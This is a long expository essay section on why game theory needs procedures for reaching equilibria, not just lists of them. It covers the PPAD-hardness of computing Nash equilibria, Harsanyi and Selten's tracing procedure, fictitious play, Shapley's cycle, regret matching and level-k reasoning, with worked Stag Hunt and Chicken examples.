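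If a single agent has to make a long series of choices with random events in between, working out whether it can achieve a given probability of success is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Even without an opponent, the agent has to plan for every way the random events might turn out. The zero-sum games in this section are easy by comparison, because a computer can quickly find a minimax strategy from a table of all the strategies and payoffs. So the difficulty depends at least as much on how long a problem is and how much chance it involves as on whether there is an opponent.

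One objection also affects Slepnev's boundary. When two players want the same thing but see different information and can't communicate, finding their best joint policy can be harder than finding a winning strategy in Reversi. These problems are as hard as any in a class called NEXP, where even writing down a solution may take exponentially long. If each player makes twenty yes-or-no observations, there are more than a million possible sequences, and her policy must specify what to do after each. Her best response to any one sequence may depend on what her partner would do after all of his. Computer scientists have proved that NEXP contains problems outside NP, but they haven't yet proved that PSPACE does.

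## Why ask for a procedure when the equilibria are known?

When two players share a utility function, finding the best joint policy also gives each of them a move, as long as they break ties the same way. In most games, a list of equilibria does much less for a player. The case for studying solution-finding procedures has four premises:

1. A player needs one move, but a solution concept may return many profiles.
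2. Which equilibrium strategy is best for her depends on which equilibrium the others are aiming at.
3. She has a reason to play her part in an equilibrium only if she knows roughly what the others will do, and this knowledge has to come from somewhere.
4. Finding an equilibrium may take more computation than any player can do.

If these premises are right, a complete theory would have to explain how a player gets from her information to a move. Different people have defended different premises. *Information Theory*, an article connecting game theory with statistical physics, combines two of them, objecting that a game may have several Nash equilibria and that these can be very hard to calculate.

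### One move and many equilibria

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, asks why a Nash equilibrium should arise when people play a game only once and the game has several equilibria. Game theorists have tried to reduce the number by adding conditions to the definition of equilibrium, but they have proposed many different conditions. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, wrote that he could easily name at least ten rival kinds of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one for games in which a move can convey information to the other players. So a player who wants to use a stricter definition to decide how to play must first choose a definition, and she needs some reason to think the other players have chosen the same one.

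The division of ten dollars illustrates the second premise. Row's best demand is five dollars if Column demands five, but four if he demands six. Each of her demands is part of an equilibrium, so telling her to play an equilibrium strategy doesn't help her choose. A reader of Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* pointed out that this is enough to show that no single strategy is best against every opponent.

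A single agent with several best acts doesn't have this problem, since she can take any of them.

### Where does the knowledge come from?

Demski's own criticism of Nash equilibrium is about the third premise. The players in the model somehow know which equilibrium they are in, but it's doubtful that they could when the game has several. In the Stag Hunt, for example, they couldn't work it out from the payoffs alone. Halpern adds that the players need common knowledge of the game itself, including who is playing and every move each of them could make.

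Demski writes that most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game repeatedly, either actually or in imagination, and learn from the results. The imagined version is called fictitious play. Spohn's Charlie and Lucy, who estimated each other's frequencies from past rounds, were an example of learning from repeated play. Demski finds it odd to explain how people play a game once by supposing that they have practised it many times, and he credits Yoav Shoham and colleagues with raising the problem. If two drivers practised Chicken a hundred times, each would have a reason to dare in the early rounds to teach the other to swerve. The practice rounds would then be part of a larger game of the kind Bernheim described.

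The larger game also has more equilibria. A group of results called the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players who repeat a game without end can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they can cooperate in every round, defect in every round, or cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones. When the pattern includes some cooperation, each player keeps to it because the other would respond to any departure by defecting forever. Demski compares this to turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, because the players now have a good equilibrium available but still have to avoid the bad ones.

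He concludes that players need to learn in order to reach an equilibrium, although he presents this as an intuition, not a proof. He grants that one can construct agents that reach an equilibrium without learning, but he finds the constructions he has seen artificial. The agents with a reflective oracle could be an example, since they play an equilibrium from the first move only because they all consult the same oracle.

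Demski also thinks that Nash equilibrium has players respond to each other too simply, since each just chooses a best reply to the others' strategies. A player whose opponent always chooses a best reply should consider which way of responding would get the opponent to do what she wants. In Chicken, she could gain by committing to daring, like Schwarz's mad driver. But if both players commit to daring because each expects the other to give way, they crash, so choosing how to respond becomes another game.

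Someone who accepts Kadane and Larkey's view could reply that Row needs only probabilities for Column's strategy, not knowledge of it. But she would still need a procedure for getting those probabilities from her information.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

The fourth premise rests on a theorem about computation. In a two-player game, equilibria are easy to find once we know which strategies each player uses with positive probability, because the remaining conditions are linear. We could therefore try every pair of strategy sets, one for each player. But if each player has 30 strategies, each has more than a billion possible sets, which makes more than a billion billion pairs. A useful method would have to avoid checking them all.

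Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a quick method for solving it would solve every problem in NP quickly. This approach doesn't suit Nash equilibrium because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

Finding an equilibrium is very unlikely to be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem, by an argument of Nimrod Megiddo's that *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains. Take the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. An assignment that works is easy to check, but when none works, there is no known way to give a short proof of this for every formula. If we could turn each formula into a game and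 work out the answer from its equilibria, an equilibrium would be a short proof whenever no assignment worked. Computer scientists think it almost as unlikely that such proofs always exist as that every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

Finding an equilibrium is instead a total search problem, one where every instance has a solution and the task is to find one. Goldberg's example is a maze with a single entrance, in which you have to find either a dead end or a place where the path splits. You know before you go in that the maze has at least one of these, because a path that never splits and has no other way out must come to a dead end.

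Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1991, largely to describe the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria. The name stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", and its basic problem, End of the Line, is similar to the maze. Points are connected by arrows, with at most one arrow leading into each point and at most one leading out. You are given a point that has an arrow out but none in, and you have to find another point where a line begins or ends. If you follow the arrows, you can never return to a point you have visited, because that point would need a second arrow leading in, or a first if it were the starting point. There are finitely many points, so the line must end.

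This is difficult because you have only a program that gives the next and previous points for any point you name. If each point is a string of 100 zeros and ones, there are about 10³⁰ points. Following a line through all of them at a billion steps a second would take about forty trillion years, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such program.

PPAD contains every search problem that we can quickly translate into End of the Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if we can also quickly translate End of the Line into it. A quick method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give us a quick method for all of PPAD.

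In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. They let the answer be approximate because some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no one can write out in full. They later extended the result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved that the two-player case is PPAD-complete too, though many researchers had expected it to be easier. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof.

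Nash proved that equilibria exist by turning any game into a function with a fixed point. In their 2009 account of the hardness proof, Daskalakis and colleagues do the reverse and turn a function into a game. The function takes each point in a cube to a point in the same cube. Three players, who each have two strategies, represent a point. Each player's probability of choosing the first strategy is one coordinate. Other players do arithmetic. For example, payoffs can make one player's equilibrium probability the sum of two others'. Together these players calculate where the function sends the point, and the three original players have a reason to change their probabilities unless the function barely moves the point. An equilibrium therefore gives an approximate fixed point of the function. Papadimitriou had already shown that finding such points is PPAD-complete. The last step is to replace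 this large group with three players whose equilibria contain the same information.

Approximate equilibria can also be hard to find. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we accept any profile in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete even if ε shrinks only in proportion to one over some fixed power of the number of strategies. If ε stays fixed, the running time of a known method grows faster than any fixed power of the number of strategies but much more slowly than exponentially. Aviad Rubinstein later showed, under an assumption about how hard PPAD is, that no method is much faster when ε is small enough. Chen and colleagues also proved that adding small random errors to the payoffs, which makes some other hard problems easy, doesn't make this one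 easy unless every problem in PPAD has a quick randomised solution.

Finding a good equilibrium is harder. Goldberg notes that determining whether a game has an equilibrium that guarantees the players a certain payoff is NP-complete. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is at least as hard. A procedure that looked for all the equilibria and then picked the best could therefore fail at either step.

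The evidence that PPAD-complete problems are hard is weaker than the evidence for NP-complete ones. If every problem in NP had a quick solution, so would every problem in PPAD, but PPAD could turn out to be easy even if NP is not. Goldberg also accepts the criticism that researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. The main reason to believe PPAD is hard is that End of the Line looks hard, since a quick method would have to jump to the end of an enormous line, whatever program described the points.

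The theorem is also about the worst case. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson's algorithm from the 1960s seems to find equilibria of two-player games quickly in practice, although it is slow on some games. Two-person zero-sum games are easy to solve, and correlated equilibria are easy to find when we have the whole payoff table. The Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma can be solved by hand. In those games the fourth premise is false, and the case for procedures has to rely on the other three.

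A reader who commented on Demski's criticism gave a more extreme example, in which the players can't calculate the payoffs. BB(200) is the largest number of steps that a certain simple type of computing machine with 200 internal states can take before it stops, not counting machines that run forever. No algorithm can calculate BB(n) for every n, and BB(200) is far too large for anyone to work out. Suppose Row can choose between 4 dollars and as many dollars as the seventeenth digit of BB(200), and Column has the same choice with the eighteenth digit. Each digit is a definite number, so the game has a definite equilibrium, but neither player can find it. If Row thinks all ten digits are equally likely, the digit is worth 4.50 dollars to her on average, so choosing it is sensible even though she doesn't know the equilibrium.

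### Two kinds of rationality

Long before the PPAD result, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished between two kinds of rationality. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon (1976) calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to someone's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The prices and nutritional requirements determine the substantively rational diet, whoever is choosing and however they choose. The study of procedural rationality is about how to find that diet.

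Simon thought there was no point in prescribing a substantively rational solution that no procedure could find with acceptable effort. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. He needs an efficient way to find a short one, and a theory that prescribes the shortest isn't much use to him. Simon also described young economists who went to work inside large American companies after the Second World War. The managers there needed a way to estimate how much an extra dollar of advertising or research would bring in, rather than advice to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue.

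Nash equilibrium is a substantive standard because it applies to the strategies regardless of how the players arrived at them. But games pose a difficulty that Simon's diet doesn't, because food prices are given and the other player's strategy is not. Without the other hunter's strategy, Row has no substantively rational choice to look for.

Binmore distinguished two ways players might reach an equilibrium. In the *eductive* way, they work it out before they play, each trying to reproduce the others' reasoning. In the *evolutive* way, they reach it by adjustment, through trial and error, imitation or natural selection, and may do very little reasoning.

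Both ways of reaching an equilibrium need a procedure, although only eductive players have to carry one out in their heads. Suppose people in a large population meet in random pairs to play the Stag Hunt, and some occasionally switch to whichever strategy is earning more. If 80 per cent hunt stag, a stag hunter earns an average of 3.2 and a hare hunter earns 3, so stag hunting spreads. If 70 per cent hunt stag, a stag hunter earns an average of only 2.8, and stag hunting dies out. The equilibrium the population reaches depends on where it started and on the rule by which people adjust, neither of which is in the payoff table.

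### Is equilibrium analysis supposed to give advice?

A game theorist could reply that equilibria don't have to give players a procedure for choosing. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe three ways to understand game theory: as a tool for recommending choices, a tool for predicting them, and a framework for understanding complex interactions. Someone who uses it only to predict or understand doesn't need to give the players a procedure. Schwarz, for example, reports that game theorists use "solution" to mean a prediction of what rational players will do.

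The reply is strongest when people have already settled on an equilibrium. In a country where everyone drives on the right, the fact that this is an equilibrium explains why nobody switches to the left. The explanation doesn't depend on how the custom began or on drivers calculating anything.

Knowing the equilibria is less useful for predicting what will happen in a new situation. In the Stag Hunt, the pure equilibria rule out the two outcomes in which the hunters choose differently, but we can't tell from them whether to expect stags or hares. Daskalakis and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't take an equilibrium concept seriously as a prediction if its equilibria are too hard to compute. In the 2009 paper, they write, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." They reason that if traders could reach an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find it quickly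 by simulating them.

One can answer that actual markets may not resemble the games that are hardest to solve. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that, to be consistent, people who think the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets should think the difficulty of finding them matters too.

Simon gives an example with only one player in which knowing the best strategy isn't enough to predict behaviour, and we also need to know the procedure people use. Experimenters showed people a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols were Xs and the rest were Os, and rewarded them for guessing the next symbol correctly. The best strategy is to guess X every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody did this. People looked for patterns and ended up guessing X about 70 per cent of the time, so they were right only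 about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Anyone who has to build a player also can't leave the choice of equilibrium open. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, made this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A theorist describing human behaviour can say that people will play some Nash equilibrium and that they choose which one, but someone designing an artificial agent eventually has to specify a learning method or some other way for it to decide.

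Oesterheld and his interviewer discuss two people walking towards each other on a path. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. People may have a local custom to follow, but two AI systems that have never met or learned to play against each other may not. Oesterheld suggests that, if nothing distinguishes the two systems, the best rule for both is to choose a side at random until they succeed. This takes two attempts on average. A designer who knew only the two equilibria would not have known to program this rule.

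Making the agents more capable doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Oesterheld points out that an agent can be extremely good at responding to its environment and still end up in a bad equilibrium. If two systems both learned to hunt hare, each would be responding as well as possible to the other, so designers who tested only how well each one responded would find nothing wrong.

Oesterheld nonetheless thinks Nash equilibrium is useful. He suspects that many game theorists would accept these criticisms but have written little about equilibrium selection because it is hard to say anything general about it. Describing how real players search for a best response is also much harder than describing the equilibrium. So someone who wants a theory of procedures can still use equilibria as a simplification until such a theory exists.

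### Doesn't a single agent need a procedure too?

If one-agent decisions can also be too hard to compute, the fourth premise doesn't separate game theory from decision theory. Simon's salesman has no opponent, and neither does a person packing a bag, who faces an NP-complete problem. Even the game with BB(200) doesn't separate the two theories, because Row's choice there doesn't depend on Column's.

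*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) argues that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations. Savage's axioms require a person to rank all the acts available to her consistently. A shopper choosing from ten goods has 1,024 possible baskets to rank. With forty goods, she has more than a trillion, and an American supermarket typically stocks more than 40,000 goods.

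Defenders of expected utility usually answer that people need only choose *as if* they maximised it. Bossaerts and colleagues reject this defence. If a person's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, she has solved the problem, whatever went on in her head, so it wasn't intractable for her. This is a good objection to the claim that people satisfy the axioms in every situation. It has less force against using expected utility as a standard for judging their methods, since a standard can be useful even if no one always meets it.

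So the fourth premise gives a reason to study procedures in both theories, while the other three give a reason only in game theory. If the salesman had a computer with unlimited speed and memory, it could check every route and print the shortest. If each of the stag hunters had one, they could find all three equilibria instantly and would still not know whether to hunt stag or hare. One hunter could try to predict the other's choice by simulating him, but she would then have to simulate his attempt to simulate her.

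An imperfect procedure also affects a single agent differently from a player in a game. A salesman whose route is 5 per cent longer than the shortest travels 5 per cent further than he needs to, however anyone else plans their trips. A player who finds an approximate equilibrium can't measure her loss in this way. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that a profile from which no one can gain much by deviating may be far from any exact equilibrium. Even if she finds an exact one, how well she does by playing her part depends on what the other players' procedures return.

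## What do step-by-step procedures add to a list of equilibria?

Game theorists have devised many procedures for choosing a move based on what a player knows. Four of the best known differ in the information they require. The tracing procedure requires everyone's payoffs and a starting belief about what each player will do. Fictitious play and regret matching require the player's own payoffs and a record of past rounds. Level-k reasoning requires everyone's payoffs and a limit on how many steps ahead to think.

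### Tracing a path from a prior

Harsanyi (1975), in *The tracing procedure*, wanted to model how rational players with only rough expectations about each other could reason their way to one particular equilibrium. The players start with a prior, which gives probabilities for what each of them will do, and each plans a best reply to it. They then gradually shift weight from the prior to each other's current plans, until they are replying only to those plans.

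Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, sets out the payoffs that the players use along the way. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, player i values a strategy at

(1 − t) × u_i(the strategy against the prior) + t × u_i(the strategy against the others' current strategies).

At t = 0, each player has an ordinary one-person decision problem. At t = 1, they are playing the real game. The procedure follows a path of equilibria through the games in between.

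In the Stag Hunt, suppose the prior gives each hunter a probability of 0.6 of hunting stag. At t = 0, stag is worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to each of them and hare is worth 3, so both plan to hunt hare. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's plan, and the value of stag falls from 2.4 towards 0. Neither has a reason to change, so both hunt hare. With a prior of 0.8, the value of stag starts at 3.2 and rises towards 4, so both hunt stag. The outcome changes at a prior of 0.75, where stag and hare are both worth 3 at t = 0.

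When the hunters' situations are symmetric, the first step determines the outcome. The later steps matter when the prior is different for each hunter. Suppose the prior probability of hunting stag is 0.8 for Column and 0.6 for Row. Row then plans to hunt stag and Column plans to hunt hare. Because Column plans to hunt hare, stag is worth 3.2 × (1 − t) to Row, which falls below 3 just after t = 1/16. Stag is worth 2.4 × (1 − t) + 4t to Column, which doesn't reach 3 until t = 3/8. Row switches first, so both hunt hare. If the prior probabilities had been 1 for Column and 0.7 for Row, Column would have switched first and both would have hunted stag.

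Liu notes that a path from the prior to an equilibrium always exists, but some games and priors have more than one. This happens in the Stag Hunt at a prior of exactly 0.75. A variant that adds logarithmic terms to the payoffs always gives a single path.

### Who chooses the prior?

The tracing procedure turns a prior into an equilibrium, so a complete theory also has to supply the prior. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, explain how Harsanyi and Selten did this. Harsanyi and Selten imagine an outside observer who doesn't know what probability Row assigns to Column hunting stag, and who treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Row will hunt stag only if that probability is above 3/4, so the observer gives her a 1/4 chance of hunting stag. The same reasoning gives Column a 1/4 chance. With these priors, each hunter's expected payoff is 1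 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so the tracing procedure leads both to hunt hare.

Harsanyi and Selten call the equilibrium that wins this comparison risk-dominant. In a two-player game like this one, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from departing alone. A hunter who departs alone from the hare equilibrium loses 3, and one who departs alone from the stag equilibrium loses 1, so the products are 9 and 1, and hare is risk-dominant. But Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so they chose an equilibrium that is better for everyone when there is one. Their full theory therefore selects stag, although their own tracing procedure selects hare. According to van Damme and Carlsson, Harsanyi and Selten knew that this ranking was hard to justify.

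Van Damme and Carlsson compared several theories that select equilibria by their riskiness. The theories all agree when there are two hunters but generally disagree when there are more, as in a hunt where catching a stag takes every hunter in the group. With two hunters, Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance favours hare when a hare is worth more than half as much to each hunter as a successful stag hunt. With three, the threshold is about 38 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the group grows, which makes sense because one defector ruins the hunt. Werner Güth's rival theory keeps the threshold at a half for any number of hunters.

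The way the players move from the prior to the real game can also affect the result. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which the players get nothing unless they all choose the same action. Its procedure starts each player at equal probabilities for all actions, adds a term that penalises probabilities near zero, and gradually gives the real payoffs more weight. With two players, the procedure leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs.

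Suppose Alice gets 16 and Bob gets 1 if both choose A, and each gets 5 if both choose B. The square roots of the payoffs add up to 5 for A and about 4.5 for B, so Dong and Zhang's process leads to A. The original tracing procedure, starting from the same equal probabilities, leads to B. Alice at first plans A and Bob plans B, but Alice switches to B at t = 0.52, before Bob would have switched to A at t = 0.67. Risk dominance also selects B, since 5 × 5 is more than 16 × 1. So players who start from the same probabilities also need to agree on a procedure. Dong and Zhang found that the square-root rule can fail with three players.

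Finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects can take far more computation than finding an arbitrary one. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved that finding the selected equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even with two players. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is only PPAD-complete. The difference comes from the lines of arrows that define PPAD. Someone who wants an arbitrary equilibrium can stop at the end of any line, but the tracing procedure requires the end of the line that starts at the prior. You can check that a point is the end of a line, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it is the end of the right line. The path can also double back exponentially many times.

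These results are about the worst case, and small games are manageable. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's full theory as a benchmark on a large collection of games. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the modified theory selected a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026.

### Fictitious play

Spohn's Charlie and Lucy, who each played a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past moves, were using fictitious play.

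We can give each player a belief for the first round by assuming some imaginary past rounds. The threshold for hunting stag is again 0.75. If each hunter starts as though the other had hunted stag in six of ten rounds, both hunt hare. Their estimates fall to 6/11, then 6/12, and they keep hunting hare. If they start with eight of ten instead, both hunt stag, their estimates rise to 9/11, and they keep hunting stag.

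The tracing procedure and fictitious play also agree when the hunters start with different beliefs. Suppose Row starts with a record of 100 imaginary rounds in which Column hunted stag 80 times, and Column starts with one in which Row hunted stag 60 times. In fictitious play, Row hunts stag alone for seven rounds before her estimate of Column's chance of hunting stag falls below 0.75, and then both hunt hare. By then, real rounds make up 7/107 of her record, or about 1/16. In the tracing procedure, she switched to hare when the weight on Column's plan reached 1/16, but she did not have to go hungry for seven rounds first.

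Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play in any two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies of the players' moves approach the set of equilibria. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reviews other cases in which the frequencies converge: games with two strategies for each player, if the players break ties in a suitable way, and potential games, where a single function tracks what any player gains by switching strategies.

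But converging frequencies don't guarantee good results. Suppose Oesterheld's two people on a path, who collide unless both keep right or both keep left, meet every morning, and each picks the side the other has used more often. The first starts with a record of 1 right and 1.5 lefts for the other, and the second starts with 1.5 rights and 1 left. The first goes left and the second goes right, so they collide. The first's record is now 2 rights and 1.5 lefts, and the second's is 1.5 rights and 2 lefts, so the first goes right, the second goes left, and they collide again. They keep swapping sides and colliding every morning. The frequencies approach one half for each side, which is the mixed equilibrium, but two people who tossed coins would pass safely half the time.

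Fictitious play can also be very slow. We can measure how far two players in a zero-sum game are from equilibrium by the total they could gain if each replied perfectly to the other's frequencies. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that reducing it to a tenth takes at most about a hundred times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Qinxiang Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it depended on ties being broken in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten strategies for each player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks like 1 over the cube root of t, so the same reduction takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends this result from the cube root to any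 positive power of t, however small. If the power were 1/10, the reduction would take about ten billion times as many rounds.

The frequencies also may not converge to a single equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples of zero-sum games with many equilibria in which the frequencies approach the set of equilibria but keep drifting within it, however the players break ties. This does little harm in a zero-sum game, since each player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium.

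### Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may never approach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard example in 1964.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row wins by matching Column's position, and Column wins by being one position ahead of Row. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each of the three positions with probability 1/3.

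Suppose both players begin with their first strategy, and a player facing a tie repeats the last move. Row wins the first round. Column then moves to Middle and wins until Row's estimate has changed enough for Row to move to Centre. Row then wins until Column moves to Right, and play continues this way around six of the nine cells. Each stay in a cell lasts longer than the one before, because the players have more past rounds to outweigh. The first seven stays last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) confirms this exponential growth by simulation. Since each new stay is a sizeable share of all the rounds so far, the frequencies never settle. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), play that starts near the equilibrium spirals away from it into this cycle.

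Although the procedure fails to find the equilibrium, the players together earn more than they would in equilibrium. In every cell they visit, one of them wins 1, so together they earn 1 per round. In equilibrium, they would spend a third of the rounds in the three empty cells, where neither wins anything, and together earn 2/3 per round on average.

### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed regret matching in 2000. After each round, a player calculates how much more she would have earned if she had played a different move every time she played her latest one. She switches to an alternative that would have earned more with a probability proportional to the average gain. Otherwise, she repeats her latest move.

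Suppose Row has played ten rounds of Chicken and dared in six. Column swerved in three of those six and dared in the other three. Daring earned Row 3 × 7 = 21. Swerving in those rounds would have earned her 3 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 24. Averaged over all ten rounds, the difference is 0.3, which is her regret for not having swerved. If she dared last time, she now switches to swerving with a small probability proportional to that regret.

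Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in any finite game, when all the players do this, their regrets shrink to zero and the frequencies of the strategy profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria. This happens because the observed frequencies, treated as a referee's probabilities, form a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has any regret. Each player can remove her own regret whatever the others do, so no one has to coordinate. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' moves to be independent of each other, which no player can bring about alone.

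However, regret matching doesn't select an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the set it approaches includes hunting stag every time, hunting hare every time, and distributions in which the hunters choose different animals three times in eight. The hunters' early moves and chance determine which of these they get close to.

### Can any such procedure always reach a Nash equilibrium?

Fictitious play and regret matching are uncoupled, meaning that a player's next move doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules that change each player's mixed strategy smoothly, using only her own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. They proved that no such rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

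If players try strategies at random, keep them while nobody has much to gain by changing, and try again otherwise, they eventually spend most of their time near an equilibrium. But nothing guides their search, so it can take enormously long in a large game.

Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in 2023 that knowing everyone's payoffs isn't enough either. They considered deterministic, continuous rules that set the players' next mixed strategies based on their current ones, and that leave the strategies unchanged at every equilibrium. For some games, no such rule reaches the equilibria from every starting point. Those games are unusual, because a slight change to their payoffs destroys this property. But they also proved a stronger theorem about approximate equilibria, which still holds when the payoffs of the games it covers change slightly. These theorems don't apply to the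 Bayesian players discussed earlier, who approach an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth, because those players' beliefs depend on the whole history of play.

### Does practice change the game?

In *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007), Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager complained that people who study learning in games often don't say what the learning is for. It might be a way of computing an equilibrium, a description of how people learn, or advice to a player. Fictitious play began as a way of computing an equilibrium. Used that way, it raises no puzzle about players' motives, because nobody is actually playing.

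Fictitious play is poor advice for a player. Suppose Column uses it in Chicken and starts as though he had seen Row swerve in nine rounds out of ten. He will dare until he thinks the probability that she dares is above 1/3. If Row dares in the first four rounds, they crash each time, and his estimate rises to 5/14. From then on he swerves and she gets 7 per round. Swerving would have given her 2 per round, so she loses 8 over the four crashes and makes it back in the next two rounds. Row does well because she plans for the whole series of rounds, while Column treats each round as a separate game.

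Demski takes up this objection in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. The objection is weaker when the rounds take place only in a player's head, since Column can't learn from a crash that only Row imagines. But then nothing ensures that the two players imagine the same history. If Row imagines two hunters who start at 0.8 and Column imagines two who start at 0.6, Row will hunt stag and Column will hunt hare.

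### Level-k reasoning

Someone who plays a game once has to stop thinking at some point. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the game, usually at random. A level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player best-replies to level 1, and so on. The procedure ends after k best replies, so it doesn't need to converge.

In the Stag Hunt, a level-0 player hunts stag half the time, so a level-1 player hunts hare, and so does every higher-level player. In Chicken, swerving against a level-0 driver, who also chooses at random, is worth 4 on average, and daring is worth 3.5. Level 1 therefore swerves, level 2 dares, and the moves keep alternating at higher levels. Two level-1 drivers both swerve and get 6 each. Two level-2 drivers reason one step further but do worse, because each wrongly assumes that the other is at level 1 and will swerve, so both dare and crash.

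People playing an unfamiliar game seem to behave more like this than like players in equilibrium. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports 93,460 choices by 4,673 people recruited online. They played 1,208 games with two strategies for each player, counted as 2,416 because people played both roles. Every game had at least one pure Nash equilibrium. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent every time, and learned no results until the end. One randomly chosen game determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

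Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on the choices and used its accuracy as a ceiling. They then scored each theory by its completeness, which is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory achieves. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent in predicting people's first attempts. A model of level-1 players, who reason one step about the other player, make some errors and dislike risk, scored 82 per cent. Errors and risk aversion account for some of that difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of level-k reasoning.

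The best models scored 96 and 97 per cent by letting the amount of error vary from game to game. People chose the better strategy less reliably when the game took more steps of reasoning to solve or when the strategies involved awkward trade-offs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity. In a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, higher scores on the index correlated modestly with longer thinking times (0.23) and less confidence in the choice (0.24). Because nobody received feedback, the study doesn't show whether people would have moved towards equilibrium with practice.

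Level-k reasoning may also make people's thinking look more orderly than it is. Golman, Bhatia and Kane (2019), in *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making*, cite an experiment in which about half the participants failed to choose a best reply to computers that they knew were choosing at random. In their own model, a player repeatedly imagines one of her opponent's moves, and each of her strategies gains support according to how well it would do against that move. She then imagines one of her own moves, favouring those with more support, and updates her view of the opponent in the same way. After a limited number of rounds, she chooses the strategy with the most support. This process is a short, random version of fictitious play, carried out in her head. On an existing set of experimental data, the model predicted people's choices in games left out of the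 fitting better than level-k reasoning and three other models did.

People choosing among equilibria apparently weigh both payoff dominance and risk dominance, whereas Harsanyi and Selten let one overrule the other. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) reports an experiment on coordination games in which each criterion independently affected what people chose.

### When thinking has a price

If people stop thinking because thinking takes effort, we can include that effort in the game. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player chooses a program, called a machine, instead of a strategy. The machine takes the player's private information as input and outputs a move. The player's utility depends on everyone's moves and on the complexity of the machines, which can represent running time, memory or anything else the player would rather use less of.

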